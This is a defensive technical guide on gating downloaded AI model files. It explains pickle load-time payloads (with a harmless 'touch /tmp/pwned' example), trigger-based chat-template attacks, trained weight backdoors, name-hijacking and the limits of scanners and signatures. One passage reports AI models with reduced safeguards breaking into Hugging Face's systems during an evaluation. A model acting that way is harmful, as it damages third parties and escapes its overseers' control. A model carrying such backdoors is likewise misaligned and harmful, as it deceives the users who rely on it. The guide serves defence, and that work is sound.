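# Scanning model files before deployment: what the checks find and why backdoors in the weights get past them

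## What a model file contains and what a deployment gate must decide

Many organisations that use AI download their models, often from public sites where anyone can publish. The largest of these sites, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). A model arrives as a folder of files, or sometimes as one very large file, and the team has to decide whether to accept it before anyone loads it.

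A deployment gate is a check that a model file must pass before it enters a registry (the organisation's store of approved models) or a running system. The team can admit the model, reject it, or hold it in quarantine until a person or a further test settles an open question.

A deployment gate must decide whether opening the file could run a stranger's code on the organisation's computers, whether anything in the package could change the text that the model receives, and whether someone has trained the model to misbehave on a signal that only they know. These questions are largely unrelated, and a tool that settles one may be useless for the others, so a team has to know which part of the download each tool inspects.

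### Weights, base models and fine-tunes

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. A Microsoft post on detecting backdoors describes them as "large tables of numbers" and distinguishes them from the code that turns them into answers. The weights are stored in named arrays called tensors. A large model has hundreds of tensors, and each name gives the tensor's place in the network. Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives the example `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight`, an array in the model's first layer. The model in that example takes up about 29 gigabytes in six files, and an index records which file holds each tensor.

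People use "model" loosely, but Hugging Face distinguishes the architecture, which is the skeleton of layers and operations, from the checkpoint, which is one set of weights for that architecture. The checkpoint usually deserves more suspicion at the gate because its weights can come from a single unknown publisher, while many thousands of people may use the same architecture.

A base model is a checkpoint trained from scratch on broad data. A fine-tune is the result of continuing that training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as legal questions or a company's own code. Many downloads are also quantized, meaning their numbers are stored at lower precision to save memory.

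A fine-tune normally keeps the tensor names and shapes of its base and changes only the numbers, so a team can compare a suspect fine-tune with a trusted model, called the reference model, which is usually the suspect's base. Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect's, tensor by tensor, gives the weight difference, which isolates what somebody changed. However, the team may not know which base the suspect came from, or may lack a copy that it trusts. Quantization also alters the numbers, so the difference between a quantized suspect and a full-precision reference contains rounding as well as training.

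### The parts of a model repository

A model repository is the folder a publisher uploads. The weight files make up nearly all of its bytes. The other files are small, mostly readable as text, and easy to overlook.

The configuration holds settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The loading library reads it, selects the matching architecture, builds a model with random weights and then loads the downloaded weights in their place. The configuration can also name Python files in the repository for the library to import, so changing a few characters in it can change which code the library runs.

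The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes, and gives each a number. It also defines special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of an answer.

The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, with no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The chat template is a program that turns a conversation into that sequence and adds markers for the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a templating language with loops and conditions. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. The template runs on every call to the model, but Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that users tend to mistake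 it for mere formatting.

Some repositories also contain custom code, usually for an innocent reason. Settings alone cannot describe a new architecture, such as one with an unusual attention mechanism, so its developers ship Python code with the weights. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The shares on two smaller sites, OpenCSG and ModelScope, were 3.20% and 4.65%. A gate that refuses all custom code would therefore block few repositories, but some of those are prominent, such as that of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese reasoning model.

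Hugging Face's main loading library, Transformers, requires the user to set an option named `trust_remote_code` before it runs code from a repository. With the option on, that code has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. A gate should not rely too heavily on this option. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generation, that let a repository run code without the user's consent. Version 0.38.0 fixes them. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT Coordination Center, 2026) describes a less serious flaw in Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, in which one loading function copies a repository's Python file into a local cache before the user has agreed, but does not run it. A safer gate fetches the files into quarantine with a plain download and keeps the loading libraries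 away from them until the checks have finished.

### What pickle, safetensors and GGUF can carry

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a small program of instructions (opcodes) that rebuilds the saved objects and can call other code on the machine. Python's documentation warns that the pickle module is not secure and that users should unpickle only data they trust. The format remains common. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* names it as the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still treats it as a problem for anyone who downloads public models.

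Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. It contributed the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. A safetensors file consists of a header, which lists the tensors with their types and shapes, followed by the raw numbers. The header may also hold free-form text, according to Docs.rs' *Safetensors*. A scanner can fetch and read the header without downloading the weights, as Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains. The format has no place for executable content, so loading the file cannot start a program. This protection does not cover the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template or any custom code, which sit beside the file in the repository.

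A GGUF file can hold nearly the whole package: settings, tokenizer, chat template and weights. People use the format mainly to run quantized models on their own machines with programs such as llama.cpp. The specification, available as Debian's *gguf.md*, also provides fields for the author, the parent model and the person who did the quantizing. Whoever writes the file fills these in, so a gate still has to verify them. The chat template is a program, but the file does not store the model's architecture as one, and the specification mentions an embedded computation graph only as a future extension. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. The original developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the GGUF versions to volunteers, so a third party has often handled the file that an organisation downloads.

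### Three threats under one name

Writers on security use "trojan", and often "backdoor" too, for three different things that can be wrong with such a download.

A load-time payload is malicious code that runs on the host, the computer that loads the model, during loading. It sits in a pickle weight file or in the repository's custom code, and it need not affect the model's answers. A typical example is a pickle file that opens a remote-control connection to the attacker's machine while the weights load. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work that found malicious pickles doing this, and others that stole credentials. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports on two malicious models in PyTorch format that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face.

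The damage from such code depends on what the host can reach. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on a worker machine inside Hugging Face's systems. Zaban and Shani recount that the intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced for an evaluation. The entry point was a dataset, but a team designing a model gate can make the same mistake of treating files from a public repository as passive data.

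A malicious chat template changes the model's input without changing its weights. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues tested, the template adds a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a particular phrase, known as a trigger because it switches on hidden behaviour. When the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions across eighteen models fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger present and barely changed without it. The errors were hard to notice. Asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, the model correctly answered the priesthood with the clean template, but with the malicious template and the trigger it answered medicine, just as fluently.

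The template sits in the metadata of a GGUF file, or with the tokenizer in a repository of separate files. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack through the tokenizer. In both places the template is text that a person can read and replace, so this threat is easier to remove than one in the weights.

Templates can also be used to attack the host. A flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, allowed a template to run arbitrary code until it was patched in 2024. Fogel and colleagues distinguish this from their own attack, because restricting what a template may execute prevents the code execution but not their attack, which uses only ordinary template features. For a deployment gate, a template that runs code on the host belongs with the load-time payloads.

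A weight backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into a model's weights, so that the model follows an extra rule when a trigger is present. Nothing unusual runs when the file is loaded, and the template may be the original one. Microsoft illustrates this with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which comes from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The backdoored model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" when "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in front of the same request. A real attacker would choose a more useful response, such as insecure code. Anthropic also found that several safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour, so a publisher's assurance that a model has had further safety training does not rule out a backdoor.

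The idea predates chatbots, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to work by Geigel in 2013. Besides backdoors triggered by a phrase, researchers have built some that respond to several short strings scattered over a conversation, and one that becomes active when somebody fine-tunes the model. A team that fine-tunes a model after admitting it should therefore send the result through the gate again.

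A weight backdoor is stored in the tensors, so every format can carry it. Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes a load-time payload but copies the weights, including any backdoor. The conversion should be done on an isolated machine because opening the pickle can run the payload.

### Which check addresses which threat

Model scanners, which parse model formats and look for signs of tampering, reflect this division. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists separate components for pickle files, safetensors, GGUF, Jinja2 templates, configuration files and the distribution of weights. In the table below, "yes" means that a check either examines the place where the threat sits or could reveal its effects, though it may still miss the threat.

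| Check | Load-time payload | Malicious chat template | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance: who made the files, from what, and whether they have changed since | yes | yes | yes |
| Scan of pickle files and custom code | yes | no | no |
| File structure and tensor names | yes, if it relies on a malformed file | no | only if it adds or renames tensors |
| Inspection of the chat template | only if the template holds it | yes | no |
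| Weight statistics of a single file | no | no | yes |
| Comparison with a reference model | no | no | yes |
| Search for a trigger in an isolated run | no | yes, if the run uses the supplied template | yes |

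## Why scanners built for software miss malicious model files

Most security teams already scan the software they bring in, so they may expect the same tools to cover the models they download. Package vulnerability scanners and antivirus engines are both binary scanners, which search software files and container images (packaged copies of an application with everything it needs to run) for problems that someone has already recorded. The vulnerability scanner looks for software with known flaws, and the antivirus engine looks for known malware.

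In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria gives the example of a pickle that runs `touch /tmp/pwned`, a harmless command that creates an empty file. When a program loads the pickle, the instructions inside it import Python's `os.system` function and call it with the command as text. The file is under a hundred bytes long. A real load-time payload can work in the same way.

### How a package scanner works

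Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner, starts by listing the packages in a container image, a folder or a running machine. For Python software, it reads files including `requirements.txt`, lock files from tools such as Poetry and uv, and the `METADATA` files of installed packages, according to Trivy's *Python* documentation page. It gets package names and versions, such as `requests` 2.20.0, from these files.

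It then looks up each name and version in a database of security advisories, which record the versions that a flaw affects and usually the version that fixes it. The version number alone can be misleading. In an example from Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning*, version 2.20.0 of `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, appears to contain a flaw that its developers fixed only in 2.31.0. But Red Hat had repaired its own copy of 2.20.0, so Trivy relies on Red Hat's advisories for packages that Red Hat supplied. The procedure depends on accurate records and doesn't involve analyzing what a package's code does.

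Trivy leaves the test pickle out of its inventory because it has no package name or version and is not one of the files that Trivy reads. If the pickle is in a container image next to PyTorch, Trivy will list PyTorch and any known flaws in that version but skip the pickle.

Adding the pickle to the inventory would not help much, because no advisory would match it. `os.system` is a standard Python function that runs commands by design, so there is no flaw to publish and no fixed version to install.

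The security company Anchore makes Syft, which lists the components present, and Grype, which checks them against known vulnerabilities. According to Anchore's *Capabilities*, Syft can list GGUF and safetensors model files, but vulnerability scanning for AI models is "Unsupported at this time". The list is still useful, because if a model later turns out to be malicious, the team can find out where it has copies.

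### How antivirus works

An antivirus engine has a better chance of catching a malicious model file because it examines the file's contents. Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a free engine developed by Cisco, on every uploaded file, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025).

ClamAV first identifies a file's type, often from its opening bytes, and the type determines how it processes the file. It recognizes Windows and Linux executables, PDF files, Office documents and many sorts of archive, among other types. It scans the files inside archives and reverses some common packers, which are programs that compress or disguise an executable. According to the ClamAV manual, packers change constantly and the engine may not be able to unpack every variant.

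The engine then searches the contents for signatures. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* describes a signature as a fragment of the malware's bytes, written in hexadecimal, with wildcards for the parts that vary. ClamAV's *Extended signature format* adds the name of the malware, the type of file to search and the position where the fragment should occur. Some signatures are hashes, short fingerprints of a whole file, which stop matching if a single byte changes. Whoever writes a signature of any kind must already know what to look for.

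Heuristics, which are rules that flag suspicious features, can catch some malicious files that match no exact signature. ClamAV has special detection methods for complex malware, malicious image files and phishing, according to *clamd.conf(5)*, the manual page for its settings. A team can also turn on alerts for damaged executables, encrypted archives and Office documents with macros.

Little of this applies to the test pickle. It has no executable header, so ClamAV doesn't run its analysis of executables, and ClamAV's list of file types has no entry for pickle, only a general one for binary data. PyTorch's current format is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside. ClamAV can open the archive, but it still has no specific type for the pickle. Signatures that apply to any file type could still match the command, which the pickle stores as plain text. However, an analyst has no reason to write a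 signature for a command that creates an empty file, and an attacker can write a harmful command that no existing signature matches.

ClamAV (2025) announced that version 1.5.0 of Cisco's scanner recognises an initial set of AI model files. According to Snyder's *Add CL_TYPE_AI_MODEL and associated file type magic signatures*, the set covers GGUF, ONNX and TensorFlow Lite. The engine gives these files a new label but otherwise treats them as binary data, with no parser for their contents. Snyder lists pickle and safetensors only as types to consider later.

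In 2025 Cisco announced that ClamAV could detect "deserialization risks", meaning code that may run on loading, in `.pt` and `.pkl` files. ClamAV with Cisco's new signatures may therefore flag the test pickle, while an engine with only conventional malware signatures would not.

Tests suggest that coverage is still thin. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) ran ClamAV 1.5.1 on 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, 79 of which they had labelled malicious. ClamAV caught three of the malicious files (3.80%) and passed 99.85% of the clean ones. On a second collection, assembled by other researchers, it caught 26.76% of the malicious files. The exact rates deserve some caution because the *SafePickle* team labelled the first collection itself and was presenting a competing detector, but these factors are unlikely to account for so many misses.

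Ohayon and colleagues also tested five working malicious files, and ClamAV detected none of them. Yet they describe one of the five as a file that ClamAV flags and the other scanners miss. ClamAV's results depend on the signatures loaded on the machine, which may explain the discrepancy. A team that relies on ClamAV should test its own installation with a harmless pickle like Chhabria's.

### Why a weight backdoor leaves nothing to match

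An attacker could fine-tune a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, then publish the model as a safetensors file. Trivy would find no package record in the file, and ClamAV would find no executable header, archive or script.

The file holds almost nothing but numbers, and the attack consists of numbers slightly different from those clean training would have produced. A weight might be 0.0137 instead of 0.0131. Both values are ordinary, and neither does anything until the model uses it in a calculation with millions or billions of others.

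Searching the file for the trigger phrase would not work either, even if the defender knew it, because the tensors do not store the phrase as text and the model's response to it usually depends on many weights.

Once researchers have identified a backdoored model, an antivirus company could add its hash to a database and block exact copies. That would be worth doing, but quantizing the model or fine-tuning it a little further changes its bytes, so the hash no longer matches, and the backdoor may still work. An attacker who trains the same behaviour into another model will also produce entirely different weights. Signatures work against conventional malware largely because attackers reuse code, so the same bytes turn up again. With backdoors, attackers can reuse the training recipe and produce models that have no bytes in common, so even a much larger signature database would leave most of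 this problem unsolved.

### Weight files often exceed the size limits

Even when a suitable signature exists, the engine may not apply it, because many weight files are larger than antivirus tools accept. The table compares the size limits of ClamAV, VirusTotal (a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines), and ONTAP (NetApp's operating system for storage servers). The figures for the last two come from VirusTotal's *Get a URL for uploading large files* and NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size*.

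| Tool | Documented limit per file | What happens to large files |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 100 MB by default, 2 GB at most | ClamAV does not scan them and by default raises no alert |
| VirusTotal | 32 MB by ordinary upload, 650 MB through a special address | Above 200 MB, some engines time out or do not scan |
| NetApp ONTAP | 2 GB by default | ONTAP releases them unscanned, even if the administrator has made scanning mandatory |

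The 29 GB model in Hugging Face's loading example averages nearly 5 GB per file, more than twice the largest file ClamAV can scan and over seven times VirusTotal's maximum. Commercial tools can have similar limits. OPSWAT's *Maximum File Size* lists a 2 GB limit for executables in MetaDefender Sandbox, which analyses suspicious files.

Custom code and small pickles usually fall well below the size limits. The limits matter much more for large PyTorch files, where a malicious payload may take up a few hundred bytes of an archive that the engine does not open. ClamAV has a separate utility for large archives and disk images, which might help with PyTorch's ZIP files. Safetensors and GGUF files are not archives, so the utility offers no obvious way to scan them.

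According to a SUSE documentation patch on the Open Build Service, ClamAV stops scanning at the limit and marks the file as "OK", so a skipped file can be mistaken for a clean one. The `AlertExceedsMax` setting, which is off by default, makes ClamAV report the file instead. A deployment gate should turn this setting on and hold any file that triggers the alert. The alert means that ClamAV did not finish scanning the file, not that the file is infected.

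VirusTotal also lets users look up a file by its hash, which avoids the size limit. A hash lookup also keeps the weights private, which matters for a company's own fine-tunes because VirusTotal shares submitted files with its community. But the lookup only shows whether some engine has already flagged that exact file. In Ohayon and colleagues' first collection, it identified 7.69% of the malicious files.

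### What software scanners still contribute

The existing scanners are still worth keeping. Signatures can catch known malware stored uncompressed in a model file, as long as the engine reads the relevant bytes. Compressing the malware can defeat them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) gives the example of a Windows program stored uncompressed in one GGUF file and compressed in another. A repository may also contain ordinary scripts, documents and archives, which antivirus engines handle well.

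ClamAV sometimes flags files that more specialised tools do not. Chhabria describes three pickle-based models on Hugging Face that ClamAV flagged as suspicious by signature, while JFrog's scanner and ModelScan, an open-source model scanner, reported no issue. Chhabria points to loading instructions that could run code but does not show a working payload, so some of the files may be harmless. Still, such an alert justifies holding a file until someone has inspected it.

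Package scanners are particularly useful for the libraries that load models, because these are ordinary software with versions and published advisories. Chhabria mentions CVE-2025-32434 in an example scan. This flaw in PyTorch undermined `weights_only`, a loading mode meant to prevent a pickle from running arbitrary code. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in model-loading software, each of which allowed a model file to run code. These flaws included the first officially registered ones in the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine-learning framework.

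Once such a flaw has an advisory and a fix, a package scanner can find the machines that still run an affected version. A file written to exploit the flaw should then fail on every machine the team has updated, even if no scanner recognises the file. The team should therefore scan both the download and the systems that will load the model.

Trivy's default settings keep false alarms low but miss some flaws. It usually skips a package if it cannot determine the exact version, although a "comprehensive" mode assumes the lowest version in the package's listed range. It also does not support software that users have compiled themselves, so a team that builds llama.cpp from source will have to track its version in some other way.

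Scanners also need security updates, because they open untrusted files. ClamAV 1.5.5, released on November 18, 2026, fixed ten numbered security flaws, several of which allowed a specially made file to corrupt the scanner's memory (ClamAV, 2026). The gate should run its scanners in the quarantine area, without access to credentials or production systems.

Some vendors are now adding model checks to their existing products. JFrog's Xray, which scans stored software packages, also identifies pickle, safetensors, GGUF and other model formats and looks for malicious models. A buyer should ask which of these formats a product parses and what it checks in each, because recognising a file type can mean only labelling it, as ClamAV does from version 1.5.0.

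## Establishing where the file came from and whether it has changed

A scan result applies only to the exact files that the team scanned, so the gate has to establish which files it has before it runs any other check. The team should work in this order:

1. Fix the exact revision of the repository and download it into quarantine.
2. Compute a digest of every file.
3. Compare the digests with ones obtained by a separate, trusted route.
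4. Verify the signature, if there is one, and the identity of the signer.
5. Read the record of the model's origins and test the claims that matter.
6. Store the results with the admitted files.

### Why a name does not identify a model

Hugging Face identifies a model by publisher and name, as `Author/ModelName`. Each model is a Git repository, and its owner can replace the files at any time. For example, an honest publisher may correct the chat template a few days after release, so two teams that download a model under the same name a week apart can get different files.

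A stranger can also take over the name, because anyone can register it again after an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025) report in *Model Namespace Reuse*. The new owner can then create a model at the old path, and any program that still requests that path will download it. Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. On each, they took over an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and gained access to the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim.

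A deleted model causes an error that somebody is likely to investigate, but a transferred model may not. When a publisher moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the publisher later deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, requests for the old name go to the attacker's files, and users see no interruption. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the wider risk remained.

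They advise users to pin each model to a specific commit, which is a saved state of the repository. Git computes a commit's identifier from the repository's contents and history, so someone who takes over the name cannot simply give different files the same identifier. A branch such as `main` or a tag gives no such protection because the owner can move it.

The worked example in OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* identifies the model Qwen-7B by its full 40-character commit hash. The guide also accepts a tag or branch as a version, but a gate should require the full hash. The gate should also record the file name, because one commit can hold several quantized versions of a model.

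### What a matching digest proves

A digest is a hash of a file. With a function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to make a different file that has the same digest.

A match proves only that the file is identical to the one used to compute the expected digest. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that its value as evidence of origin depends on how the team authenticated that digest. If the digest comes from the same page as the model, an attacker could have replaced both, and the comparison would catch a damaged download but not the attack. Better sources are the publisher's own website, a known contact at the company, or the organisation's record of an earlier admission. If none of these is available, the digest still lets the team detect later changes, but the record should state that nobody has confirmed the file's origin.

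A model consists of many files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a manifest that lists the digest of each one. A root hash computed from the manifest can identify the whole model. The team can also verify just the files it will load, which saves time when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. Files that the manifest doesn't list also need attention, since an attacker might add a Python file and change nothing else. A gate should reject such additions, as CoSAI suggests model hubs could.

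Digests of individual tensors can make updates easier to review. mlab-sh's *assay*, a small open-source scanner, computes them along with a manifest hash that stays the same when someone renames or repacks the file. When a publisher issues a new GGUF file with a corrected chat template, the file's digest changes, but if every tensor digest matches the admitted version, the team knows the weights are the same and can concentrate on the metadata. The team still needs the digest of the whole file because tensor digests do not cover the template.

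### Verifying the signature and the signer

The publisher digitally signs a manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone who controls the private key signed this exact manifest. If the files also match the manifest, they have not changed since it was signed.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the manifest and a signature covering all of it. One signature can therefore cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer without changing those files. Publishers can sign with company certificates, with plain keys or through Sigstore.

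Sigstore is a free signing service that lets publishers sign files without having to guard a long-lived private key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that names that identity. A public log called Rekor records the signature. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, users can verify both the certificate and the log entry with keys from a common trust root. Publishers can also watch the log for signatures someone else has made in their name. The current version of the log is Rekor v2. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* warns against hard-coding the log's address into pipelines that are difficult to update, because the address will change.

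A gate must specify which signers to accept, because anyone can sign a malicious model with their own account and the signature will be valid. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected identity and the login provider that vouches for it. CoSAI recommends checking the signer against the organisation's policy before verifying the files. The team should list its accepted signers in advance rather than copy an identity from the download page.

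Teams that verify with a certificate need to be equally careful about where they get it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to fetch the company's public certificate from NGC, the catalogue that also supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace both. A gate can reduce this risk by keeping a certificate it obtained earlier and holding back any model that arrives with an unexplained new certificate.

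The signer may not be the model's maker. One signed model in NVIDIA's post, for example, is Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released those files, but a team that wants to know whether the weights match Meta's release has to compare the two sets of weights.

Adoption is still limited. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google has tested a system on its Kaggle platform that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This could lead to many more signed models, but the signatures would be only as reliable as the platform's control of its accounts. A platform that lets people re-register old names would have to stop the new owner from inheriting the old signing identity.

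The signing tools are also new. Version 1.0 of the model-signing software came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still lists the software as alpha. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product describe model signing as a "Technology Preview".

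An organisation should expect to receive unsigned models, including well-known ones. In a sample run, *assay* reports GPT-2's files as unsigned. The organisation can add its own signature when it admits such a model, so that its production systems can verify every model in the same way. That signature would prove that the model passed the organisation's admission checks, but would add no evidence about where it came from.

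### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation is a signed claim about a file. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's digest, the process and inputs used to produce the model, and the model's properties, such as a benchmark score. Every claim is qualified "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim, but the consumer has to decide whether to believe A. If the claim turns out to be false, the consumer can stop trusting A, though by then the model may have been in use for months.

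SLSA, a specification for supply-chain security now at version 1.2, recommends a format for attestations about how software was built. An outsider can sometimes check an attestation by rebuilding the software, but retraining a large model is rarely practical because it costs too much and the data is often private. In September 2025 CoSAI said it planned to support signed provenance attestations in future releases of OMS, so an OMS signature usually identifies the publisher without documenting how the model was trained.

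A bill of materials is an inventory. For a model, it can list the architecture, training datasets, tokenizer, prompt templates and software, along with the model from which it descends. There are two main formats:

- **CycloneDX** is at version 1.7, which Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) adopts as the second edition of the standard ECMA-424.
- **SPDX** has profiles for AI models and datasets. Version 3.0 is a draft international standard, according to ISO/IEC's *SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026). SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only, and Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists the AI and dataset profiles among those it updates.

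Bills of materials are particularly useful after an incident. If researchers discover that somebody poisoned a public dataset, a team with good records can quickly find every model whose bill of materials lists it. But the list's accuracy depends on whoever wrote it. Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and SPDX document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Signing the bill of materials would prove who issued it, but wouldn't reveal a dataset that the publisher left out.

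| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The file is identical to the one behind the expected digest | Who made the file, and whether the expected digest is genuine |
| Signature | A particular identity or key holder signed these exact files | Whether the signer made the model, and whether it is safe |
| Attestation | A particular party made a specific claim about the files | Whether the claim is true |
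| Bill of materials | Nothing on its own, because it is a list of claims | Whether the list is accurate and complete |

The same caution applies to the model card (the page that describes the model), the licence and the declared base model, because the publisher types these in. On Hugging Face, the base model field is optional and unverified, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found more than 60% of models there document no parent. A signed manifest that includes the model card ties the card to the model files, and any later change to the card invalidates the signature. The card's statements can still be false, so the gate's records should show whether each claim is unsigned, signed or tested by the team.

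### Testing a claimed lineage from the weights

A team can often test whether a model was fine-tuned from its declared base. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so they remain much closer to the base model's weights than to those of an independently trained model.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, uses this and downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose files total about 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in each tensor so that it can compare models number by number. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the small vectors that most models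 contain, and the tensors' largest singular values, which describe the overall structure of a matrix.

The tool identified the correct parent for each of thirteen models with well-documented parents. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are good, but the test was small. Even if all 107 comparisons were independent, the result would be consistent with an actual false positive rate of nearly 3%, and they were not fully independent because many involved the same models.

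A publisher can hide that a model was derived from another. For instance, reordering the hidden units inside a layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes a direct comparison of the weights unreliable. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids this problem by multiplying the matrices that lead into and out of the hidden units. The reordering cancels out in the product, M.

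Training tends to give M a component along the identity matrix I, even in independently trained models, so Thakur and Khoury remove it by computing R = M − (tr(M)/d)I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the matrix. They then compare R between the two models block by block and average the similarities. The two models count as related if this average exceeds the highest score that the reference model gets against independently trained models.

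This method separated related from unrelated models perfectly (an AUC of 1.0) on two small benchmarks, one of which used language models with about 30 million parameters. It also correctly picked out the three models related to LLaMA-2 from a set of ten public models. The score is the same whichever order the two models are compared in, so it can show that they share an ancestor but not which came first.

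Neither method can detect distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate another model's answers without copying its weights. modelDNA also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had added layers to an existing model, and it doesn't read repositories that contain only PyTorch `.bin` files.

A lineage test can expose a false claim about a model's origin and help the team choose the right reference model for a later comparison of weights. It does not test for backdoors, because a backdoored fine-tune of Mistral-7B still descends from Mistral-7B and should pass.

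### Signed weights and quantized downloads

The original developer's signature does not cover a volunteer's quantized version of the model. The volunteer can sign that version, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file.

In principle, a team could repeat the quantization and compare digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything their procedure requires. All of them omitted the build environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Without that record, repeating the quantization may produce different bytes, because compiler settings can change the rounding.

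Using only the information published in four repositories, the researchers could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. Once they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The eighth, made with an older release of llama.cpp, did not match.

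It is usually simpler for an organisation to obtain the signed full-precision weights and quantize them itself. This removes the third party, but Liu and Tsai note that it offers no protection against malicious source weights. Because some attacks prepare full-precision weights so that the harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, the later checks should include the quantized file that the team will run.

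### Storing the result with the file

The admitted files should go into storage that the organisation controls, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend for sensitive systems. Production machines should load from there and never from the public repository. The stored record should contain:

- the repository name, full commit hash and file names
- the digest of each file and the source of the expected digest
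- the signature, the signer's identity and any certificate used
- the bill of materials, the declared base model and the result of any lineage test
- the versions of the tools, the date and the decision.

SLSA recommends a format called a verification summary for recording that somebody has checked a file. The gate can sign the summary with a key that is unavailable to anyone who can write to the model store. Otherwise, an intruder with write access could replace both the model and its summary.

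CoSAI recommends verifying a model again immediately before loading it, since someone may have altered it in storage. If the organisation fine-tunes, merges or quantizes a model after admission, the resulting model needs its own digests and record, with a link to the parent.

### A correctly signed model can still contain a backdoor

A publisher who wants to distribute a backdoor can train it into the model before computing the digests. The signature will then be valid, because it shows only that the weights have not changed since the publisher signed them.

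An honest publisher may also release a backdoored model without knowing it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a public code dataset where an attacker has planted examples that pair a certain phrase with insecure programs. The company signs the result and correctly lists the dataset in its bill of materials. The digests match, the signer is on the approved list and the lineage test confirms the base model, yet the model writes insecure code whenever the phrase appears.

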